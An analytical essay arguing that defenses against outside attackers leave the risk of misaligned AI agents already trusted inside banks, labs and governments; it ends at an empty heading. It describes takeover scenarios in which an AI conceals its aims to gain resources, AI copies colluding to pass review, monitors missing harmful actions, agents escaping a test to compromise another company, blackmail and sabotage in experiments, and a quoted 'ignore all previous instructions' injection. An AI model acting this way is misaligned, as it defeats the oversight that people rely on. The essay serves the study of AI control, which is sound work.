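# Perimeter Defense and Misaligned AI Already Inside Trusted Institutions

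## The claim and what it assumes

Most security starts by separating those who may use a system from those who may not. A bank might spend heavily on keeping unauthorized users out by patching its servers quickly, making staff log in with hardware keys, encrypting its traffic and paying outside testers to try to break in. A thief who wants to move money out would then have to steal a credential, trick an employee or find a flaw the testers missed.

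Now suppose the same bank gives an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own, with an AI model choosing the steps) the job of approving payments to suppliers. An agent whose goals differ from the bank's could approve an improper payment without breaking into anything. Its approval would arrive through the proper channel with a valid key, so the money would go out even though the encryption and hardware keys worked as designed. Other measures might still catch the payment, such as a cap on amounts, a second approver, or a clerk who compares invoices with deliveries.

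An argument about catastrophic risk from AI rests on the same contrast. Much of the technology proposed for protecting society against dangerous AI resembles the bank's first set of measures. Critics reply that it does little about AI systems that laboratories, companies and governments have already let in.

### Four terms

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memorandum on AI in the US government, defines an AI system as *misaligned* when its goals, and so its actions, differ from what its developers or deployers intended. In the example, the deployer is the bank and the developer is the company that trained the model. The definition excludes plain error, such as when an agent misreads a decimal point, because the agent has the goal the bank intended but fails to achieve it. It also excludes ordinary fraud, such as when an agent follows instructions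 that a criminal hid in an invoice, because the threat still comes from someone outside.

*Authorized access* is an institution's permission to use its systems, data, money or decision processes. Pistillo and colleagues include access to facilities, networks and personnel, as well as a "special understanding" of how the organization works and where it is weak. Security specialists call a person with such access an insider, and the memorandum applies the word to AI models.

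*Perimeter defense* covers measures that keep those without authorized access from getting in or doing harm. Firewalls are the obvious example, but the term also applies outside computing, as when a company that makes DNA to order turns away customers it cannot identify.

*AI takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A bank agent that diverts supplier payments falls far short of this. The term is also narrower than "loss of control", the more common phrase in policy documents, because a system can be outside anyone's control without controlling anything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

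### The defensive program known as d/acc

The well-known defensive technology program d/acc began in late 2023, when Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, published an essay called "My techno-optimism." Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued for technological progress of nearly every kind. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up.

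Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the underlying idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Buterin's version calls for building technologies that favor defense over attack, and adds the political condition that doing so must not give central authorities more power. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (January 2025), expands the name as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

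The condition comes from two fears. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast on global risks, Buterin said he takes seriously both the case that AI will kill everyone and the case that it will produce a totalitarian world government. Putting one powerful body in charge of AI might prevent the first outcome but cause the second. On this view, defenses that ordinary people and small communities can run themselves seem to reduce one danger without increasing the other.

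Buterin divides defense into four domains. In the 2025 essay, he also asks how an AI would take over the world and gives three answers, each matched to a different domain.

| Domain | Examples from the essay | Takeover route it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Solar power and batteries that make communities more resilient | None listed |
| Biological | Air filtering, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines | The AI creates a "super-plague" |
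| Cyber | Formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), sandboxing (running a program in a closed compartment), secure hardware | The AI hacks our computers |
| Information | Community Notes (user-written corrections on the platform X), prediction markets | The AI persuades people to trust it, or to distrust each other |

The right-hand column has no entry for an AI system that received its access as part of its job. The closest entry is persuasion, which includes an AI that convinces people to trust it. But an institution that has connected an agent to its payment system already trusts it, perhaps for good commercial reasons and without any persuasion by the agent. An attack by such an agent is also harder to recognize. Buterin separates cyber defense from information defense by how readily people can agree on who the attacker is. Theft from a digital wallet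 is an easy case, but a payment that an authorized agent approved may not look like an attack to anyone.

With d/acc, Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He warns that the center is often the source of risk, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster. But he mainly has in mind protecting people *from* a center that has gone wrong. A household with clean air and a secure phone is safer no matter which government, company or AI system released the virus or wrote the malware. It is much less clear what that household gains when the misaligned system is inside its own bank or the ministry that decides its benefits.

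### The argument in steps

1. Much of the defensive agenda works by stopping actors who lack access.
2. AI systems already hold authorized access in laboratories, firms and governments.
3. A misaligned system could do much of what a takeover needs with that access.
4. Inside routes, meaning paths to takeover that begin with authorized access, carry a large share of the risk.

*Conclusion:* hardening against outsiders leaves much of the risk of AI takeover in place.

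The argument above would apply even if every defense on Buterin's list arrived early and worked as designed. This makes it different from the objection he calls the most compelling he received, which was about timing. That objection holds that if superintelligence is only a few years off, vaccine networks and provably correct software will arrive too late, so someone also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin conceded part of it to 80,000 Hours, calling it a fair critique that his list of technologies matters most on a fifty-year timeline.

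Premise 1 would be false if most of the agenda worked the same way regardless of who attacks, or restrained people with access as well as those without. An air filter removes a virus from a room regardless of who released it, and such protections can be called attacker-independent. Nobody disputes that some exist, but the premise is about proportion, so it depends on what counts as part of the agenda, and people disagree about that. Nielsen reports hearing well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others call them "obviously" offensive, and he finds similar ambiguity in missile shields and even, in some circumstances, vaccines.

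The same technique can also fall on both sides of the line. Sandboxing keeps a stranger's code away from the owner's files, but it can also confine a program that the owner chose to run. Buterin also suggests two policies: legal liability for AI harms and, if something stronger proves necessary, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. A cut of that size would affect a misaligned system inside a laboratory as surely as one outside. Buterin presents both policies as stopgaps alongside the defensive technologies. Premise 1 is weaker if they count as part of the defensive agenda.

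Premise 2 is the easiest to check because it concerns the present. It would be false if AI systems had nominal access, meaning that they held no credentials of their own, never touched a live system, and only drafted text for a person who made the decisions. Intermediate cases are harder to judge. For example, a rule that a human must approve each action limits a system's access only if the human actually examines what they approve.

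Premise 3 is about what access makes possible and does not require that any current system be misaligned. AI developers also treat these two questions separately. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a threat in which a model that can take powerful actions inside an organization tampers with the organization's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of AI safety research. The company also states that it does not believe the model has the kind of dangerous coherent goals that would make this likely. Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses eight pathways for such sabotage, from deliberate underperformance on safety research to interference with decisions in major governments. These reports establish that a leading developer considers the mechanism worth analyzing, but not that it could lead to takeover.

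The premise would be false if takeover needed steps that no institution's permissions cover. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post written partly with AI assistance, otto.barten and Martin (2025) sketch a scenario with three stages. An AI system first becomes deeply integrated into the economy and perhaps the military while concealing its aims. It then uses that position to gain control of resources and manufacturing. Finally it strikes, possibly with tailored biological agents or large robotic forces. It can complete the first two stages because it is trusted. In the third, it may face the air filters and secured networks that d/acc recommends, and an AI system with every permission at one company is still an outsider at others. Buterin makes a version of this argument in his reply to *AI 2027*, a detailed takeover scenario. If the last stage is necessary and well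 defended, access helps a misaligned system much less than premise 3 assumes.

Premise 4 is about the share of AI risk that comes from systems with important permissions, not the total size of the risk. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at around 8 or 9 percent, but someone who puts it at 50 percent could agree with him about how the risk divides. The premise would be false if most of the danger came from systems without important permissions, such as stolen models, freely downloadable models used by strangers, or systems that escape and attack from wherever they end up.

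In a second scenario from otto.barten and Martin, an AI system attempts a sudden assault on infrastructure during or shortly after its development. They write that the threat comes from its abilities rather than its position in society, yet the system starts inside a laboratory. If that were enough to make a route "inside", premise 4 would be true almost by definition, since every AI system starts on somebody's computers. The premise is only interesting if the permission itself helps the system along the route.

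### A strong version and a weak one

This argument has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, outside defenses are nearly useless against AI takeover. In the weak version, they may remove a good deal of risk, but an unacceptable amount remains however well they work.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Let *s* be the share of takeover risk that runs through inside routes. Let *o* be the fraction of the outside risk that perimeter defenses remove, and *i* the fraction of the inside risk that they happen to remove as well. The portion of the original risk still standing is then

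*s*(1 − *i*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *o*).

Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the risk comes from inside trusted institutions, and that the defenses remove 90 percent of the outside risk but none of the inside risk. Then 64 percent of the original risk remains, which is a lot, so the weak version holds. But the defenses are still useful, because they have removed more than a third of the total. If they also halve the inside risk by hindering misaligned insiders, 34 percent remains.

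The formula gives the strong version only if *s* is close to 1 and *i* is close to 0. If 95 percent of the risk is inside and the defenses have no effect on it, at least 95 percent of the original risk remains, however good the firewalls are. The strong version therefore needs stronger premises than the four given. "A large share" in premise 4 has to become "nearly all", and "much of what a takeover needs" in premise 3 has to become something like "everything it needs, without ever meeting an outside defense". For both versions, the formula treats *s* as fixed, but a capable misaligned system might turn to its permissions precisely because the outside routes had closed. Some of the risk that the defenses appear to remove would then have moved inside.

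Even the weak version bears on d/acc. In the 2025 essay, Buterin grants that liability rules and a pause on computing power would only buy time, and he proposes using that time to build defensive technologies, which he considers more stable. If the weak version is right, a world that had finished building those technologies would still have to deal with the AI systems it had deployed in its own banks, laboratories and ministries.

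## What makes an AI system an insider

An institution that deploys an AI system needs some protection against it, and can model that protection on how it already guards against its customers or its staff. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares the two approaches in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025). Protections that work well against customers can be close to useless against staff, so which protections will work against an AI system depends largely on which group it resembles.

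### Users and engineers

Facebook lets strangers type anything into a new post, but nothing they type should show them someone else's private messages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers run their own code on its computers, but that code should never open another customer's private files. Software enforces both rules without anyone watching. Shlegeris calls systems "manifestly safe" if they are designed to stay secure no matter what a user enters. This approach suits users because there are too many for staff to supervise and each needs only narrow access.

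The engineers at these firms need much more access. Some can log in directly to machines that hold users' data, and an engineer could also slip something harmful into their code. A fixed rule strict enough to block every such act would probably stop them from doing their jobs, so the firms require several engineers to approve a sensitive command and a colleague to read new code before it runs anywhere it could reach private data.

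Engineers are harder to guard against than users because they have broad access. But there are fewer of them, and they can't keep testing the defenses until they find a weakness, because a firm that catches them trying can fire them or have them arrested. Shlegeris describes the difference between users and engineers as a spectrum. Firms also pay staff to hunt for hackers who have got past the automated limits, and they give engineers sets of pre-approved commands so that engineers seldom need unrestricted control.

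Shlegeris argues that AI systems doing engineering work inside an AI company combine the difficulties of securing against engineers and against users. They need an engineer's broad access, and like users they can outnumber the people watching them. He reports that security staff at AI companies often imagine treating these systems as outsiders, by giving them a small, locked-down set of tools and access to nothing else. He suspects, but isn't sure, that the work will require too much access for these restrictions to hold. He also grants that defenders have advantages. Research on *AI control* tries to exploit these advantages to use an AI system safely even if it is misaligned.

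His point about numbers is hard to dispute, because a company that wants another copy of a model needs only the computing power to run it. Several readers objected to the point about access.

### Whether the work needs broad access

One commenter guessed that a company could get at least 80 percent of the benefit of an internal AI system with no more than 20 percent of the access, and suggested having the system ask when it needed more. Another pointed out that software can work under restrictions that a person would not tolerate. An employee who had to request permission a thousand times for the same step would quit, but an AI system can request access to specific database rows for a single task with little delay. If that is right, some of employees' broad access exists to keep their jobs bearable, and a company has no reason to give that access to an AI system.

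A related proposal splits the job among agents, so that some write code in a test environment, others review it, and others guard sensitive data and release it only for a good reason. The commenter who described it doubted that companies would stick to it, because one agent that does the whole job is cheaper and easier to set up. Someone else replied that most software companies don't give human developers full control of the live servers, even though developers would work faster with it.

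Nobody in this exchange had data. The disagreement seems to depend partly on a technical question another commenter raised, whether short-lived agents with narrow tasks can do most of the valuable work. If much of that work needs a system with long-term memory, more like a long-serving employee, then a company loses a lot by splitting it into small tasks, and Shlegeris's guess looks better.

A few readers rejected the comparison with staff. hmartyb argued that AI is a tool, the next step after scripts and macros, and that an administrator can control it like any other automation. On this view, an AI system is easier to manage than a person because it won't plug in a USB stick it found in the parking lot. The argument holds for a script, which does what its text specifies, but a reply in the thread said it holds for an AI model only if the administrator restricts the model to a fixed list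 of permitted actions. Telling a model not to delete the security checks is less reliable than making it unable to delete them, because over enough tasks some model will ignore the instruction.

The description of AI as a tool fit much of everyday practice when the thread appeared. In one commenter's account, an employee hands a task to a coding assistant, reads the result and submits it as their own work, and colleagues review it as usual. The employee remains answerable for the code. The tool description fits much less well when an agent takes on the task and deploys the code itself.

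### The official definition

Under the US government's definition of an insider threat, whether an AI system has intentions matters less than hmartyb's argument suggests. The *Govt Best Practices Guide Insider Threat* from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to an organization's resources". The threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The National Insider Threat Policy of November 2012 has nearly the same wording, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* objected that the policy lumps very different people together. It does so because it classifies people by their access, regardless of their motives.

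Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, divide the definition into two elements. An insider has authorized access and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. They argue that AI models now meet both. Models already work on US military networks, some of them classified, and in experiments models have leaked information, attempted blackmail and sabotaged tasks. They caution that misbehavior in a test designed to provoke it doesn't show that a model will misbehave in use.

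Pistillo and colleagues call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. This seems right about what can go wrong, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. But the claim is too strong when applied to prevention, because many protections against human insiders depend on facts about humans.

Pistillo and colleagues' main complaint is that the rules are out of date. They find that most US frameworks refer to "a person" or to "personnel", including section 951 of the 2017 defense authorization act, a Pentagon instruction on insider threats, and the operating manual for contractors who handle classified information. A program that follows one of these texts may have no procedure for an AI model that leaks a file.

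Replacing "person" with "entity" in insider threat rules would be easier than adapting the programs themselves to AI systems. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), which explains how agencies should meet 26 minimum standards, advises them to bring together the offices that hold information on employees' backgrounds and conduct, such as human resources and counterintelligence, and to train the workforce to recognize warning signs. Human resources would still have no such records on a language model. Some of the standards would carry over, though. The guide also points to a directive that requires monitoring of user activity on all national security systems, and an AI agent using an account on one of them would presumably leave a record of its activity, as an employee does.

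CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published a revised insider threat guide on September 9, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the guide's new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) highlighted that the guide omits AI systems that are themselves the source of the risk.

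Companies seem to have moved faster. The security vendor Trellix surveyed 600 corporate security chiefs, and 78 percent of them include AI agents and other machine identities in their definition of insider risk, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Google has adopted similar language, according to Rowe's *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'* (2026). At least one existing definition needs no change to cover AI systems. The IT Law Wiki lists a version that defines an insider as an "entity inside the security perimeter" that uses its access in ways nobody approved.

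This broad definition covers much more than misaligned AI. At PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, an agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database along with its backups. The chief executive blamed blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. This was insider harm in the government's sense, but nothing in the account suggests that the agent was misaligned, and it may simply have handled a routine problem very badly.

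Trellix's figures have the same limitation. On average, careless or accidental acts by staff and other trusted users made up 43 percent of the insider incidents in its survey, deliberate abuse by the same people 29 percent, and AI or autonomous systems 28 percent. The figures don't separate misaligned agents from those that made mistakes. Because the argument about takeover concerns only misaligned insiders, a count of AI insider incidents is useful evidence about AI systems' access but very weak evidence about misalignment.

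### Borrowing from personnel security

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) take the comparison with people further. Paul Martin used to run the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition also fits AI if "entity" replaces "person". They worry that specialists in vetting and monitoring staff mostly don't think about AI, and that AI experts mostly don't think about insiders.

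Martin and Mercer think the differences among known human insiders also apply to AI. Insiders may intend harm or cause it by accident, and they may act alone or on orders from a foreign state. Some hide what they do. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a RUSI commentary from January 2025, Martin and Mercer predicted that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones because they can take in more information and spot more patterns in it. Insiders also differ in how much access they have and how much more they gain. Employees often keep old permissions when they change jobs, and an AI system could persuade a manager that it needs new ones to finish its work.

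When an insider becomes a threat also matters. Most known human insiders became threats after they joined. An AI system might likewise change after deployment, because of new data or edited instructions, or it might have a harmful tendency from the start. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term *agentic insider threat* for a system that acquires a wrong goal in training, with no outside adversary involved. If misaligned goals mostly arise that way, most AI insiders will be threats from the start, which is rare among people. A manager who watches for a change in behavior would then have no trustworthy early period to compare against.

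Martin and Mercer would apply the basic structure of personnel security to AI, separating checks made before trusting a system from monitoring afterward. They acknowledge that personnel security is an immature field and that many of its customs have little evidence behind them. AI developers can therefore borrow mostly good questions from it, and some of its usual answers don't apply to AI.

### Where the comparison with people fails

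Of the safeguards used against human insiders, vetting transfers least well to AI systems. Before hiring someone for a sensitive post, an employer may check identity documents, criminal records, past jobs, debts and associates. Martin and Mercer conclude that none of these checks has a direct equivalent for an AI system. The nearest equivalent of a CV is a *model card*, in which the developer describes a model's purpose and test results. Martin and Mercer also imagine a public body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, keeping a record of models' past wrongdoing.

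Testing partly makes up for a model's missing life history. An employer can't run a job applicant through thousands of staged temptations, but a developer can quickly do that to a model. However, a misaligned model could behave well in the tests and differently afterward. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* claims that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, but this follows from its definition of the threat as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation and diverges only in use. Whether a real misaligned model could behave correctly in every test is an empirical question.

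Fear of punishment also keeps many employees honest. An AI agent can't lose a salary or go to prison, and Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system meaningfully accountable. Commenters on Shlegeris's post disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that people behave because misconduct follows them into their next job, whereas most AI agents have no lasting identity for it to follow. Another replied that companies do replace models that perform badly. Replacement protects the company from further harm, but it deters only a system that in some sense cares about being replaced, and such a system might hide its misconduct to avoid replacement.

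An AI agent's speed also makes it harder to stop. Respondents to Trellix's survey said they need about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, Help Net Security reported. An agent can take far more actions than an employee in that time. Nitin Pillai of the security firm Appgate, quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*, doubts that human investigators can step in quickly enough. Requiring a second signature helps with employees partly because it slows them down. Requiring one for each of an agent's actions would restore that delay but lose much of the benefit of deploying the agent.

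AI insiders also have a disadvantage compared with human insiders. Martin and Mercer note that most AI systems still can't act directly on physical objects, so they can't carry a box of documents out of a building or cut a cable, though robots are narrowing that gap.

Copying changes the situation more than any of this. If one of a hundred human developers keeps deploying unsafe code, the company can fire that developer and lose about one percent of its team. A commenter on Shlegeris's post observed that if one of a hundred agents running on the same model does this, any fix affects all hundred. A company that depends on those agents may hesitate to switch them off. But the agent's behavior is also stronger evidence about the other ninety-nine than a human developer's behavior usually is about the rest of the team.

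### Correlated failure

Reviews and joint sign-offs work because the people involved differ. Another commenter on Shlegeris's post argued that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to rob their client, but would find it much easier if they shared one brain and only pretended to be separate people. *Correlated failure* is when many AI instances fail in the same way at once because they share a model or similar training.

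Different models already share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

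Newer models show the same thing in a task closer to reviewing. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two responses was better, on examples where the right choice was already known. They ran five small, freely downloadable models with two styles of prompt, which gave ten judges, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would give equivalent evidence is roughly

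*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which comes to about 3.5 here. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Hossain and colleagues found that leading AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. This is a problem for Martin and Mercer's suggestion that models from several vendors check one another as human colleagues do. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time.

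These were ordinary mistakes, made by models with no known reason to let an error pass. To illustrate the effect of such mistakes with invented numbers, suppose an AI agent's harmful request needs approval from two AI reviewers, each of which misses a harmful request 10 percent of the time. If the reviewers err independently, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both miss it about 6 percent of the time. A reviewer that wants the harmful request to succeed is a worse problem than one that makes mistakes.

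Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that both reviewers are copies that share the requester's aim and so approve anything it asks for. Otherwise they err independently, with a 1 percent chance that both wrongly approve the request. The chance that the request gets through is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50.5 percent.

The same method gives the figures below for other cases. The person in the last column also misses 10 percent of harmful requests but never shares the agent's aim.

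| Chance that the AI reviewers share the requester's aim | Two AI reviewers | Three AI reviewers | Two AI reviewers and one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50.05% | 5.05% |

Adding a third AI reviewer cuts the risk tenfold if the reviewers are independent, but hardly reduces it if they may share an aim. The chance of a shared aim keeps the risk above a certain level, no matter how many copies are added. Adding a human reviewer lowers that level a lot, even though the person in this example is no more careful than the AI reviewers.

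Nobody knows the real chance of a shared aim, and 50 percent is not an estimate of it. The calculation also assumes that copies with the same aim will cooperate. Two instances of one model with different instructions might not recognize what the other is attempting, or each might simply pursue its assigned task, in which case the true figure is lower. The person may also do worse than the table assumes, since someone who has just watched two reviewers approve a request will probably look at it less closely.

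### Hard cases

Since an insider at one institution is still an outsider at others, asking whose permission a system has settles most of the borderline cases.

A thief who logs in with an employee's password has the employee's access without the employer's permission. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* points out that the thief may at first look like the employee to anyone watching the account. In an interview with SecureWorld, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust counts compromised credentials as a third kind of insider incident, besides malice and negligence. That makes sense for people who monitor accounts, because the same odd behavior can reveal all three. It would be misleading in the argument about takeover, where the thief is an outsider because the thief had to get past the perimeter and better defenses against theft would have helped. An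 AI agent that steals an administrator's password to exceed its own permissions is an insider with respect to the access the company gave it and an outsider with respect to everything else.

In *prompt injection*, the threat comes from an outsider, who hides instructions where an agent will read them, as with the fraudulent invoice. Martin and Mercer give the example of a planted order to ignore all previous instructions and reveal senior managers' salaries. The agent has permission to see the salaries, so under the US definition it is an unwitting insider. But it isn't misaligned, and a defense that keeps the planted text out would prevent the harm.

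A real incident may involve both an insider and an outside attacker. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares British guidance on human insiders with a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for a company called RobotCorp. The safety case did not cover the possibility that an AI system might influence employees toward harm or open the company's systems to someone else with bad intentions. A misaligned agent could use its permissions to let in an attacker who would otherwise have had to break in, and the perimeter defenses would then fail because of an insider.

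A vendor's model working in a client's systems is easier to classify. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* lists contractors, vendors and repair workers as examples of insiders, and a model with the same access belongs in the same category. It is harder to decide who should monitor the model. For human contractors, the National Insider Threat Task Force describes a relationship among three parties: the agency, the contractor and the government body that supervises the contractor's security. The Task Force leaves the agency to work out with the other two who will monitor the contractor's staff and who will respond to a problem. With an AI model, the client can see what the model does in its systems, but the vendor trained it and may replace it with an update. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade can introduce new risks if nobody examines it as closely as the original. The vendor may also have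 put the same model into hundreds of other institutions, where it could fail in the same way.

The word "misaligned" is also ambiguous in the vendor case. A model might do what its vendor intended and still work against the client, for instance by favoring the vendor's products. The client then has an insider problem caused by the vendor's people, which a contract or a lawsuit might deal with. Those remedies would do little about a model whose goals neither company intended.

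Finally, an agent may break out of the company that runs it and attack another. In July 2026, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) treats the intrusion as insider risk. That is a fair description for OpenAI, which had put the agents on its own machines and given them a task. To Hugging Face, however, the agents were outsiders with no permission to enter, so perimeter defenses were the right kind of protection, even though they failed. Whether the attack counts as an inside route depends on how much the access OpenAI had granted helped the agents. If a stranger running the same model on rented computers could have done as much, the intrusion is better evidence of the model's hacking ability than of the danger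 of trusting it.

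## How much access AI systems now hold

The premise that AI systems are already inside trusted institutions supports an argument about takeover only if those systems can reach things that matter and act on them. A chatbot that can open a company's staff handbook has authorized access, but it could do little damage with it.

### Access, authority and reliance

*Access* is what a system can reach, such as files, networks, code or money. *Authority* is what it can do there without a human's approval. *Reliance* is what would stop if the institution removed the system.

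An AI system can have wide access without having much authority or being heavily relied on, and the same is true of the other two. A search tool that covers a ministry's entire archive has wide access but no authority, because it only finds documents for people to read. A program that blocks suspicious card payments has access to little besides the payments, but it can stop them without human approval. If the bank has let go of the staff who used to check payments by hand, it also relies heavily on the program.

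Authority is the hardest of these to measure because it depends on whether people examine what they approve. Most published figures count users, agents or lines of code, so they don't measure this.

### Claude's work inside Anthropic

AI companies give their own models unusually sensitive access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists what these models, and the employees who use them, can often reach: the infrastructure that trains new models, safety tests, security controls, private code and model weights. Anyone who copies the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, can run that model. Delaney and colleagues expect the access to widen, because models meant to automate AI research need code, computing power and training systems to run experiments.

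The most detailed figures here for a single company come from Anthropic, about its own model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

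The 80 percent figure shows that Claude's work reaches much of the company's software, perhaps nearly every part of it. It is weaker evidence of Claude's authority, because it measures how much code Claude wrote, not who decided to accept it. Anthropic says engineers still direct and review the work.

But Claude also plays a growing part in review. Before proposed changes can merge, an automated Claude reviewer now checks them for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a good result, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the slowest step at Anthropic. Letting the automated reviewer decide more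 often could speed this up. But Claude would then write most of the code and also be the main check on it, which brings back the problem of reviewers that share a model with the author.

Anthropic also describes Claude working on live systems. After a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, but little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer overseeing it estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic doesn't say how closely the engineer read the changes, which would be much more work than confirming that the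 errors had stopped.

### Who leads the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the R&D Automation Index, a prototype that tries to measure authority more directly. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude then "leads" the work.

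Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least about 64 percent was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely. None of the measured work reached AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries a risk. The categories also depend on the word "supervises", which could mean reading every step or glancing at a result. The index therefore does not establish that Claude has the final say over a quarter of the research.

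Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. That month it analyzed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system examines activity afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

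Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The 50 that the monitoring system sends to a person are therefore about one in every one or two million. Employees also look at the work of agents they started themselves, so people must see a larger share than that, but nobody could approve each decision individually. At ten seconds each, a billion decisions would occupy more than 17,000 people full time for a month.

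Many of those decisions are presumably trivial, such as opening a file, but software still approves most of what the agents do. The monitor may block few actions because the agents rarely attempt anything harmful, or because it rarely detects harmful actions. To find out which, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches.

### Whether Anthropic could do without it

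Anthropic quotes one employee who hadn't written any code in about five months. Another describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are anecdotes, but they suggest that some staff would find it hard to do the work themselves again.

The company's surveys also support this. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. By October, staff with the most capable internal model estimated about twelve times as much on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that estimate is accurate, such an employee would lose more than nine tenths of their output without the model.

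Taken at face value, these figures are probably too high. Anthropic thought its March figure was somewhat exaggerated, and the October one came from informal Slack polls and interviews. The same investigation found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, which is a large change but far less than twelve times. People wrote the code for Anthropic's first models, so removing Claude would presumably slow the company badly but not stop it. In a race with competitors, that slowdown might be enough to make managers reluctant to remove it.

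### What outsiders can confirm

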